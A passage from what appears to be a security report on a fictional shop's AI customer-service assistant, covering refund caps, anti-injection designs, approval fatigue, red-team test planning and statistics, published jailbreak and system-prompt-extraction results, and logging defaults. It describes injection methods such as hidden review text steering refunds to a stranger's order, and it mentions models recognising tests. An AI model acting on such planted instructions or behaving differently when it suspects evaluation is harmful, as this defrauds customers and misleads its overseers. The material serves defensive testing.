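The shop's refund function has a limit of 50 euros per conversation, enforced in code. But a visitor can keep opening new conversations, and 1,000 of them could yield 50,000 euros without any refund exceeding the limit. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a secure design for agents, identifies the same weakness in checks that examine one call at a time, because several payments can each stay under a cap and exceed it together. To prevent this, the refund function has to track refunds across conversations.

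Suppose an attacker controls 40 customer accounts and holds 1,000 conversations in a day.

| Limits in force | Most the shop can lose that day |
|---|---|
| 50 euros per conversation | 50,000 euros |
| Also 50 euros per customer per day | 2,000 euros |
| Also 500 euros per day for all customers together | 500 euros |

The shop also needs a limit per order, so that nobody gets back more than they paid. Even with that limit, refunds of up to 50 euros on 3,000 parcels a month could total 150,000 euros. A daily cap of 500 euros would still allow 15,000 euros in refunds over a month if nobody looks, so reaching the cap should alert someone.

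An attacker can use up an overall cap and leave honest customers without refunds, so requests above the cap should go to staff instead of failing. The function also has to check and update the running total in a single step. Otherwise, simultaneous requests could all be checked against the same remaining balance and together exceed the cap. Paying refunds only to the original payment method removes most of a stranger's motive for fraud, but it doesn't deter a customer who wants to keep the goods and get the money back.

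### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

Permissions and caps limit the damage when a model attempts a harmful action. The designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected are all meant to work earlier, by making it impossible for untrusted text to trigger such an action once the model has read it.

| Pattern | How it would work in the shop | What it costs in usefulness | What an attacker can still do |
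|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show my last order", and never reads the result. | It can't discuss the result or handle a request that nobody listed. | Steer the choice, but only within the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model settles its sequence of tool calls before it reads reviews or other outside text. | It can't change course when a result calls for a different step. | Alter the content of a planned call, or attack through the customer's own message |
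| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each review and returns only "mentions a broken zip: yes or no". | Everything that doesn't fit the answer format is lost. | Falsify the answer for that one review |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text. A second reads it but has no tools. Ordinary software passes the second model's answers along as sealed variables. | The first model can't react to what the text says. | Put false or harmful words into text that a customer later reads |
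| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program for the whole task, and the program calls the tools and any model that reads outside text. | The task has to be predictable enough to program in advance. | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The model turns the customer's message into a database query. The software then deletes the message before the model writes its reply. | The reply ignores anything that the query left out. | Influence the query |

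For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. Their example is a furniture shop whose assistant doesn't read product reviews, so the main danger is the customer's own message. This report's fictional shop feeds reviews to its assistant, so it would have to remove them or give them to a model without tools.

Tests of CaMeL, a research system that uses the code-then-execute pattern, give an idea of how much the pattern can increase token use and reduce task completion. *CapLite* (2026) reports that only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an agent without defences. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), CaMeL completed 30% of ordinary tasks. In *ActGuard* (2026), no attack on CaMeL succeeded on the AgentDyn benchmark, but it also completed no tasks under attack.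 All three papers promote rival defences, so their results may understate CaMeL's performance. However, *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks can make defences look safer and more useful than they are, because the tasks are short and predictable.

The loss depends mostly on the kind of work. *Trident* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to handle whatever the caterer requests by email, which no one can plan before reading the email. *Trident* lets the planning model receive a limited number of facts from text like this, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. It completed between 54% and 74% of tasks of this kind under attack, depending on the model.

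An address change, by contrast, always takes the same steps, so the shop would lose little by fixing them in advance. The shop could let the assistant read reviews only in conversations where the order tools are off. A customer who wants a refund because other buyers report the same broken zip would then have to wait for staff, unless the shop built the yes-or-no reader from the table.

Adding more defences doesn't always help. *DefenseComposer* tested a stack of four defences that stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. With a pair of defences, 0.4% of attacks got through and the agent completed 77.5% of those tasks. If a vendor claims to block every attack, a reviewer should also ask how many ordinary requests still succeed.

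### When human approval helps

Some actions remain risky even after these steps, so a person is usually asked to approve them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this for actions that have a high impact or serious consequences if they go wrong, and wants the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. The choice of approver also matters, because the customer's own confirmation helps against hidden text in a review, but only staff can refuse a dishonest customer.

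Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The article gives stronger evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% blocked it. About 17% did so when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

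The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Other research on agents describes similar behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them users had turned approval off altogether, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects.

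What an approval prompt shows affects how many harmful actions people approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. When the screen showed only a description of the next step, people approved 55% of the harmful actions. The figure fell to 32.5% when the screen showed the exact details of the action, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps. It was 24.2% when the screen also combined these facts into one statement of the consequence, but the study was too small to establish that this last step helped. The median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds with the added information.

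Setting rules in advance avoids the problem only if people commit to them. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Some first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In this group, 148 actions went beyond the user's request and still took place, and participants had approved 133 of them. The group blocked fewer such actions than people who simply approved or rejected each action.

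Approval therefore works best when requests are rare and the approver can see what will happen. The shop can reduce the number of requests by making actions reversible. For example, the 12-hour hold in its risk assessment means staff don't have to approve every address change. They could concentrate on refunds above the daily cap, with a screen that shows the order, how the software verified the customer, and any earlier refunds. These facts should come from the order system, because a model that has been tricked may also write a misleading summary.

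To check whether staff consider each request before deciding, a reviewer can ask how many requests each person handles in a day, how long they spend on each, and how many they reject. If someone has approved 400 refunds in a row at three seconds each, the inventory should list the refund tool as having no human approval.

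## Adversarial testing: how to run it and what the results can show

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, checks whether an attacker can actually get an assistant to misuse its tools in the ways the inventory shows are possible. With permission, a tester poses as a dishonest customer or writes a review containing malicious instructions for the assistant, then records the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the tester's aim.

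### A test plan for the shop

The shop needs to give written permission before testing starts. It can authorise attacks on its own assistant but not on the vendor's or the model provider's servers, so the tester also needs the vendor's consent and has to stay within the provider's terms of use. The permission should list the testers, the dates, the accounts they will use, a spending limit for model calls and a person who can stop the test at any hour. It should also cover what happens if a tester comes across a real customer's data. A sensible rule is to stop, keep only what proves the fault, and tell the shop the same day.

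Testers should do most of their work on a staging copy that has the same model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and limits as the live system, but uses invented customers, a payment account in test mode and a mail server that stores messages instead of sending them. Small differences between the two systems can spoil the test. For example, if whoever builds the copy gives it a new service account with narrow permissions, the testers won't discover that the live account can edit every order. They should therefore repeat a few harmless attempts on the live assistant, using orders they placed themselves, to check that the two behave alike.

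The aims of the test come from the risk assessment. For the fictional shop they might look like this:

| Aim | What the tester tries in the shop | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Leak data | Get an invented customer's home address, starting from an order number | The address turns up in the chat, an outgoing email or a web request |
| Misuse a tool | Divert another customer's parcel, or collect a refund that the policy forbids | The order or payment record changes |
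| Promise something false | Get the assistant to offer a discount or return period that doesn't exist | An employee who knows the policy reads the reply as a commitment |
| Run up costs | Make one conversation use far more of the model than a normal one | The usage meter passes a limit that the shop set beforehand |

The tester pursues each aim both by typing in the chat and by planting text in a product review, because a defence may stop one route but not the other.

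The shop can use lists from OWASP to find aims it forgot. OWASP's 2025 top ten for applications built on language models begins with prompt injection. Its entries on disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (tools with more power than the job needs), misinformation and unbounded consumption correspond roughly to the four aims in the table. A separate OWASP list covers agents, and OWASP's AI Testing Guide describes test procedures for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. A shop that rents its model mostly needs the application procedures. The lists are general, so a shop that worked only from them might never test whether a stranger with a packing slip can divert a parcel.

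### Judging success by effects

A tester who reads only the chat will miss some actions and record others that never happened. The model may write that it has refunded an order without calling the refund function, or it may refuse after the call has gone through. The tester therefore checks the order system, the payment record and the stored mail. To detect leaks, it helps to give the invented customers names and addresses that occur nowhere else, then search for these in everything that left the system, including in translated or encoded form.

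Yang, Na and Choi (2026) provide an example of good evidence in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*. They gave a ChatGPT-based chatbot an invented birthday and asked it to summarise a web page they controlled. Hidden text on the page led the chatbot to request another page from their server, with the birthday in the web address. The birthday then appeared in the server's access log, which confirmed the leak without anyone having to interpret the chatbot's reply. This showed that the leak is possible, but they give no success rate for the whole chain.

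False promises are the exception to judging by effects because the reply itself causes the harm, so someone has to decide whether it amounts to a commitment. Testers often leave this decision to a second language model, which costs little but is vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation as the assistant. A person should at least read every reply that the second model classifies as a successful attack and a sample of the rest.

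### How many attempts are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were above this bound, the tester would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. For more than about 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound.

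| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance that an attacker with that rate succeeds at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 25 | 11% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Ten failed attempts therefore provide very little evidence about the success rate, and even after 300 the rate could still be 1%. Totals can also mislead, because a vendor that reports 300 failed attempts may have spread them over 12 aims. That is 25 attempts per aim, so the upper bound on the success rate for any single aim is 11%.

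The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and in 63% after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, those rates would be 38% and 99%. The gap probably arises because some attacks work quickly against a given model and task, while others hardly ever work, however often they are repeated.

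So varying the wording of a test matters more than repeating it. If one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 1%, but a tester who sends the same wording 300 times will most likely find nothing. Trying 60 wordings five times each is better. The formula is then only a rough guide, because five tries of one wording provide less information than one try each of five different wordings.

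Limits enforced by ordinary code take far fewer attempts to test. If the refund function rejects 51 euros once, it will reject 51 euros again. The tester can call it directly with a few awkward values, such as a negative amount or text instead of a number, and reserve repeated attempts for the parts of the system where the model decides.

The same arithmetic applies to retests, which the shop should run after every fix and whenever the model, the system prompt or a tool changes. Suppose an attack succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and the vendor reports a fix. If the fix changed nothing and the true success rate is 10%, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 attempts in a second round will fail. Running more attempts reduces this risk. The retest should also include new wordings, since the vendor may have blocked only the sentence in the test report.

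### What ordinary manipulation achieves

The most likely attackers of a shop's assistant are customers who want something they aren't entitled to. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages in the role of such customers, covering ten kinds of service, and sent them to five models. Two of the five, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far the model had given in. Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

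The attack success rate was about 56% for airline support, 28% for a hotel front desk, between 13% and 17% for a bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline, and between 2% and 6% for a healthcare portal, a housing chatbot and a second-hand marketplace. After adjusting for the kind of service and the judge, Zhang estimated success rates of 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5 and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The most effective technique, splitting a request into parts that each look harmless, succeeded 26% of the time.

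An airline shouldn't read too much into the 56%, because with an average of ten messages per service, the airline messages may have been better written. The models also had no tools and each gave only one reply, so a "success" means that the model agreed to something, but no money moved. That agreement is close to the real harm for a shop worried about false promises, while for a shop worried about refunds, the success rate measures how often the refund function would have to refuse.

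The second experiment covers far more models but addresses a narrower question. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini set out to test 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, sometimes steered by a researcher, tried to extract the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 couldn't be tested, for example because they handled only audio.

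Most of these models revealed the code easily. For 183 of them, a single message asking the model to translate or rephrase its instructions was enough. The agent got the code from another 59 while working alone for about five and a half hours. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were among the models that revealed it. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did not, although the researcher steered the agent through thousands of further conversations with them.

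A newer model evidently helps, but the headline share of models that leaked doesn't measure how easily a particular one leaks. Serpa and colleagues stopped counting after a model's first leak, so a model that leaked once in many attempts counts the same as one that leaks every time. The catalogue also includes small models and role-play models that a shop would be unlikely to choose. The code had no stated purpose, so the results don't show whether a model would guard a customer's card number more carefully.

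Whichever model the shop uses, it can easily limit the harm by keeping passwords, access keys and confidential rules out of the system prompt, so that a customer who extracts it gains little. Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP's advice that deployers should neither treat the system prompt as a secret nor use it as a security control.

### Filters and hardened prompts

After a bad test result, deployers often try to harden the system prompt or add a filter. Prompt hardening means adding or rearranging instructions, such as marking the customer's text as untrusted or repeating the rules at the end. A filter is a separate program that checks text before the model reads it or before the customer sees the reply. Either can go live within a day, so reviewers will often see them.

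*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine set-ups, one with no defence. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off and three secrets in its system prompt. A second copy of the model attacked it in rounds of ten messages, kept the most promising messages, rewrote them and added new approaches. Each reply received a leak score between 0 and 1, with 0.3 for each complete secret it contained.

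| Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | Leak score of 0.9 or more by round 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt against revealing secrets | By round 49 |
| Markers around the customer's text | By round 84 |
| System prompt declared to outrank the customer | By round 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | By round 277 |
| All of these combined | 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but never a whole secret |
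| Filter that blocks replies containing text from the system prompt | No recorded leak in 500 rounds |

The numbers of rounds are a rough guide, since Deep and colleagues report repeated runs only for set-ups with the filter on replies. But the experiment clearly shows how a short test can mislead. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the defence with rules at both ends had leaked only a fragment of its instructions. By the formula, 250 attempts without a leaked secret put the success rate below about 1.2%. That bound may well have been right, but some 2,500 attacks later, after a long run of attempts that achieved almost nothing, the attacker suddenly got nearly everything.

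Deep and colleagues conclude that only the filter on replies can be relied on, citing 15,000 attacks without a leak. This result is weaker than it looks because the filter blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt, and the scoring looks for much the same text. An encoded secret would pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. The attacker learned from the scores, so it was not rewarded for finding such leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge the gap with encoded and reworded secrets. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

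The paper's data support the combined defences more than its conclusion does. Without the filter on replies, the combination never scored above 0.1 in 5,000 attacks, which is too low for even one complete secret to have leaked. Layering imperfect defences helped, at least against this attacker and over that many attacks.

An exact-match filter also solves only part of the shop's problem. It can stop a known access key from appearing in a reply, though keeping the key out of the prompt would be better. It can't check whether an address in the chat belongs to the customer who is asking, and it doesn't apply to refunds.

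### Attackers who adapt

The best-known test of such defences is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and companies. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adjusted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

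Two forms of prompt hardening let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adjusted ones. A model that its developers had trained to resist injections let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adjusted ones. Of four attack-detection filters, three failed over 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The successful messages often looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many legitimate messages.

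The original tests came out so well mainly because they used fixed lists of known attacks. A defence can learn to recognise those attacks, which stay the same after they are blocked. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes the same difference for jailbreaks, noting that an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt learns where a defence is weak. If a vendor reports that its product blocked all 500 prompts in a public collection, the reviewer should ask what happened when someone who knew the product tried to get round it.

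Results also depend on whether the tester knows the latest technique. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues tried to make a chatbot on ChatGPT 5.3 follow instructions from a web page. An older technique worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). A new one, which leads the model to misread which text contains the current request, worked in 121 of 168 (72%). A tester with only the older technique would have reported that the chatbot was fairly robust. But the researchers knew in advance what the user would ask and worked only in Korean, so the 72% may not hold when the request is unknown or in another language.

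Human testers remain useful for this reason. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In the subset of cases used to compare them with an automated search, the participants as a group succeeded every time, and the search succeeded 69% of the time. Few shops could hire 500 testers, but one person who has read the system prompt and the refund policy can spend a day trying attacks that no public collection contains. A program can run the known attacks.

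A small shop may face weaker attacks than those Nasr and colleagues ran, but one determined person can find a wording that works and post it online, and everyone else then needs only one try. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and, with the filters, let the attacker see the filter's confidence score, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They consider filters worthwhile against unsophisticated attackers, and someone after a 50-euro refund may give up after ten tries.

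### The laboratories' own figures

Model providers now publish the results of prompt injection tests, and recent results are much better. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, made its largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder, browser attacks on the model failed in all 129 test scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an outside test of indirect injection.

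These improvements give a shop with an older model good reason to upgrade. But a result of zero doesn't prove that attacks never succeed. If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. The result also depends on the attacker. For an earlier version of its browser extension, Anthropic described an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. That is a far more demanding test than a fixed list of attacks, but it may not try a technique like the one Yang and colleagues devised.

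Comparing providers is harder because they disclose different things, as VentureBeat found when it set the injection results of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta side by side. A buyer who needs a comparison can run the same 300 attempts against two models in the staging copy, which also tests them with the shop's own prompt and tools.

A newer complication is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong author cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state indicated that the model took the situation for a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse.

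The audit looked at general behaviour, not injection, so a shop can't correct its own test results by subtracting 43%. But a staging copy full of customers called "Test User 7" could cause the same problem. Realistic invented data takes little effort to create, and a tester can run some attacks with both kinds of data to see whether the results differ.

### What a clean result is worth

Failed attacks cannot prove that an assistant is safe, however many are tried. Nasr and colleagues argue that the best result a defence can get from an evaluation is that the evaluation did not show it to be broken. Serpa and colleagues take the same view of the 50 models that did not reveal the code, since other attempts might have succeeded. Attackers also have more time than testers, and the provider may replace the model the week after the test. The deployer therefore has to design for the worst case even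 if every attack in the test fails, as David C advises.

The shop should still spend part of its budget on testing rather than putting all of it into design. One diverted parcel in the staging copy is enough to prove a fault, whereas a clean result needs statistics to interpret. Serious faults can also take very little effort to find, as with the 183 models that revealed their code after one message. Limits written in code need testing too, because they can contain mistakes. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's safeguard, for example, accepted an amount that was not a number.

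How much the success rate of attacks on the model matters depends on which other controls limit the damage. If refunds are capped at 500 euros a day, an attacker reaches the cap with ten refunds of 50 euros. That takes about 200 attempts on average at a 5% success rate, and about 1,000 at 1%. A script can make either number of attempts in a day, so a better model mostly gives someone more time to notice the attack, while the cap determines the loss. For refunds, the shop should test the cap first.

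False promises are different, because no function checks the model's words before they reach the customer. The shop can use pre-approved answers for questions about returns and discounts, but wherever the model writes freely, the shop relies mainly on how often the model avoids making false promises. Most of the repeated attempts in the chat should therefore test these freely written answers.

The test report then has to say what the testers did, in enough detail for somebody to disagree with it. For the fictional shop, an entry could read:

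> Between 1 and 3 December, two testers made 300 attempts to get a discount that doesn't exist, using 60 wordings five times each, in English and German. None succeeded. They tested a staging copy with the live model version and system prompt. They did not test other languages or text hidden in reviews. The test should be repeated after any change to the model, the prompt or the discount policy.

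## Conversation logs: what to record and why the record is often missing

A test report covers only the testers' own attempts. To find out what happened when a real customer or attacker used the assistant, the shop needs a conversation log. This is a stored record of messages, retrieved passages, tool calls and results that is complete enough to reconstruct an exchange. A transcript is much less complete because it contains only the words that appeared in the chat window. An audit log lists who opened which file or changed which setting, usually without the conversation.

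### The fields that allow reconstruction

| Field | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When each step happened, on the same clock for every system | Nobody can match a chat to a refund |
| Conversation and identity | A conversation ID, the account that the software verified, and how it verified it | Staff may take a name typed in the chat as proof of who was there |
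| Versions | The exact model, system prompt, tool definitions and limits in force | Nobody can tell whether a later fix addresses the fault |
| Messages | Everything the software sent to the model, in order, and everything that came back | Text that never appeared in the chat window stays hidden |
| Retrieved passages | The text as the model received it, with its source, author and date | An attacker can edit or delete a review after it has worked |
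| Tool calls | The function, its arguments, the login it used, and the result or error | Staff can't tell a refund from a claim that one was made |
| Filter decisions | Which filters ran, on which text, and what they blocked or changed | Staff can't tell a filter that missed an attack from one that was off |
| Approvals | Who approved what, what the screen showed, and how long the decision took | A reflexive click counts as a considered decision |
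| Configuration changes | Who changed a prompt, tool, limit or permission, with the old and new values | The shop can't say which rules applied on the day |

A log of the messages sent to the model is more useful than a log of the chat window because those messages include passages, tool results and history that the visitor never sees. In some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, the visitor's browser supplied that history, and some plugin dashboards hide messages that a visitor has inserted. The server that calls the model should therefore write the log when it sends each request.

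The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, has a shorter list: who used the tool and when, the request, the data sources, the tool actions, and administrative changes such as new plugins. A small organisation could start with this list, but it leaves out the model's reply, which is the main evidence when a customer says the assistant promised something.

Sending the same message again cannot recreate a missing record, because the model may answer differently and the review it read may be gone.

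Logging every request in full takes much more space than storing the conversation once, because the software resends the whole conversation with each new message. If each of 20 exchanges adds 500 tokens, the requests contain 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens in total, compared with 10,000 in the conversation itself. That is still only about 400 kilobytes of text, so a thousand such conversations fit in half a gigabyte. Storage costs may be a concern for a service with millions of users, but they are not a good reason for a shop to go without logs.

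### A disputed refund

On 3 December, a customer of the fictional shop asks the assistant for a refund because the zip on her jacket broke. She gives the order number, 10482. The assistant replies that it has refunded 45 euros. On 8 January she complains that the money never arrived.

If customer service has only the transcript, it can see the promised refund but not what happened afterwards. The model may have promised the refund without calling the refund function, or after a call that returned an error. The bank may be slow to process the refund. If the browser stored the history, the customer may have written the promise herself. The payment system shows no refund on order 10482, so an employee would probably conclude that the model made up the refund, pay her 45 euros and close the case.

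That conclusion is wrong, as the full record shows:

| Time | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | The visitor is logged in to the account that placed order 10482. System prompt version 31 and a refund limit of 50 euros are in force. |
| 14:02:09 | The search tool returns three passages. One is a jacket review, posted on 1 December, that contains instructions for the assistant and another order number, 10977. |
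| 14:02:10 | The filter passes the customer's message. It does not check retrieved passages. |
| 14:02:14 | The model calls the refund function for order 10977 and 45 euros. The payment key carries out the refund and returns a reference number. Nobody has to approve it. |
| 14:02:17 | The assistant tells the customer that it has refunded 45 euros. |

The payment system confirms that the money went to the stranger who placed order 10977. The shop still owes its customer 45 euros, but it now knows it is dealing with an attack. It searches the log for the review and finds 14 conversations that retrieved it. Three of them, including this one, led to a refund on the stranger's order. The shop would not have found the review from the transcript alone. It can now delete the review, contact the other two customers and make the refund function check who owns an order.

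The matching order number makes it very likely that the review caused the wrong call, but the log doesn't prove it, since a model can also confuse two numbers on its own. The shop can test this by running the conversation several times in the staging copy, with and without the review.

All this depends on the record still existing. If the shop had deleted chats after 30 days, this one would have disappeared on 2 January, six days before the complaint.

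### What the platforms record by default

A deployer may assume that the platform behind the assistant keeps a full record. In late 2026, the defaults were as follows:

| Platform | Does it store the conversation text by default? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | No | The deployer decides after switching logging on |
| Azure OpenAI | No | The same |
| Google Cloud | No | The same |
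| OpenAI's own interfaces | Yes for Responses and Conversations, mostly no for Chat Completions | At least 30 days for Responses; until deletion for Conversations |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Yes, with exceptions | 30 days |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | No | The receiving system decides |

Conversation logs can have gaps even after someone turns logging on. In Amazon Bedrock, through which companies rent models from several providers, the logging setting applies to one account in one region, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. A company that expands into a second region has no log there until it turns logging on again. The feature also records only calls that go through an endpoint (a network address for requests) called bedrock-runtime. It misses calls through another endpoint, bedrock-mantle, even when they use the same programming interface.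 A developer who switches to bedrock-mantle could therefore stop the logging while the assistant keeps working normally.

Bedrock logs can omit the text of long conversations. A log entry holds up to 100 kilobytes of input and the same of output, and AWS puts anything larger in its S3 storage service. If the deployer has set up logging only to CloudWatch, with no S3 location for larger data, the text of the largest requests is missing. Those requests may well include the most persistent attacks.

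Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* explains that a deployer can log only a fraction of requests to save money. A sample is fine for measuring quality but nearly useless for a dispute. The refund conversation needed at least three model requests: one to search, one to call the refund function and one to write the reply. If the software selects requests independently, a 10% sample has a one in a thousand chance of containing all three, and a 50% sample has a 12.5% chance. The log also omits any request and response that together exceed 10 megabytes, and for Gemini models the version field often contains only "default".

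Azure stores usage figures automatically but keeps no detailed resource logs until someone creates a diagnostic setting, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. Even then, the logs don't include prompts and replies, according to *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, a guide from Elastic, which sells log software. To record the text, the deployer can route requests through a separate Azure gateway and turn on message logging there. The gateway splits messages above 32 kilobytes into numbered pieces, which an investigator has to reassemble, and has a limit of 2 megabytes per message, according to Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs*.

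Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI agents, also has a tracing feature, which records step by step what the software did. Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent about whether tracing is on by default. Microsoft describes it as off by default but also states that Foundry automatically captures server-side traces for agents running in its portal. In code that developers write themselves, the setting that adds chat text to a trace is off by default. Microsoft advises developers to turn this setting on while they build and debug, and off in production to protect sensitive data. A deployer who follows this advice and has no other log will have full records of only its test conversations.

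OpenAI stores more, partly for its own purposes. It keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. The shop shouldn't count on these logs in a dispute, because OpenAI keeps them to enforce its own policies. Customers can be approved for Zero Data Retention, which excludes their content from the abuse logs. It also turns off storage for the Responses and Chat Completions interfaces, even if the customer's software is set to turn it on. A deployer that chose this option for privacy has to keep its own log.

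Copilot Studio has the most helpful default of these platforms because it saves transcripts automatically. But an administrator can switch saving off, and Microsoft warns that switching it back on does not make conversations from that period available. The transcripts also leave out answers based on documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, though a reviewer of a staff assistant may most want to see those answers. Agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot have no such transcripts.

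The 30-day limit in Copilot Studio comes from an automatic deletion job. Microsoft's *Download conversation transcripts in Power Apps* shows how to replace it with one that keeps transcripts for longer, such as 12 months. According to the same page, the software stores a scrambled version of the user's ID. If the chat window doesn't pass on an ID, each conversation gets a new one, so an attacker who opens 1,000 conversations looks like 1,000 different visitors.

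Much monitoring software follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the model's name and the number of tokens. Messages, system instructions, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results are optional. Even if a log includes retrieved documents, the standard requires only each document's ID and relevance score. In the refund case, the log would then contain the review's ID but not its text, and the reviewer could since have deleted the review.

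Other developers have chosen the opposite default. AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records both inputs and outputs once a developer has connected it to a monitoring system. A reviewer therefore can't tell what a log contains from the platform's name and needs to open an entry.

### Who holds which part

Even with every logging setting on, the record is split among several companies. The shop's website records which account was logged in. The vendor's server has the assembled prompt, the passages and the tool calls. The model provider receives the requests and replies and may keep them for a while. Only the order and payment systems have proof of what changed.

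The customer's identity is the easiest part to lose. Google Cloud offers one log with the caller's identity and another with the text, and its *Enable Data Access audit logs* shows that neither contains both. The caller is also a program, in the shop's case the vendor's software, so the log doesn't identify the customer in the chat. If the software uses a standard access key, Google attributes every request to the same service account.

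A shared conversation ID can connect the parts if the vendor's software passes it along. On Bedrock, AWS fills in every field of a log entry except one, which is reserved for the caller's own labels. The vendor can put the ID there. The order and payment systems should store the same ID with each change. Without it, staff have to match records by time, which is unreliable when two customers ask for refunds in the same minute.

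The model's maker may have a better record than the deployer. For a few Claude models, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Google Cloud can pass prompts and replies to Anthropic in real time so that Anthropic can watch for abuse, whether or not the deployer keeps its own log.

The contract with the vendor is the best place to settle who keeps which records. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests asking suppliers what logging they offer for prompts, retrieval sources and tool actions, and how long they store data. The shop should also ask for a sample export before it signs, and agree on how quickly the vendor must deliver a record after a complaint.

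### When the log itself is wrong

If an organisation has auditing on, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email, creates an audit record whenever someone uses it. According to Microsoft, the record includes the user, the time, the model and the files that Copilot accessed. The record can also flag a suspected jailbreak in a message or a prompt injection in a file. It identifies messages by number and has no field for their text. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found the text in separate compliance records in the user's mailbox.

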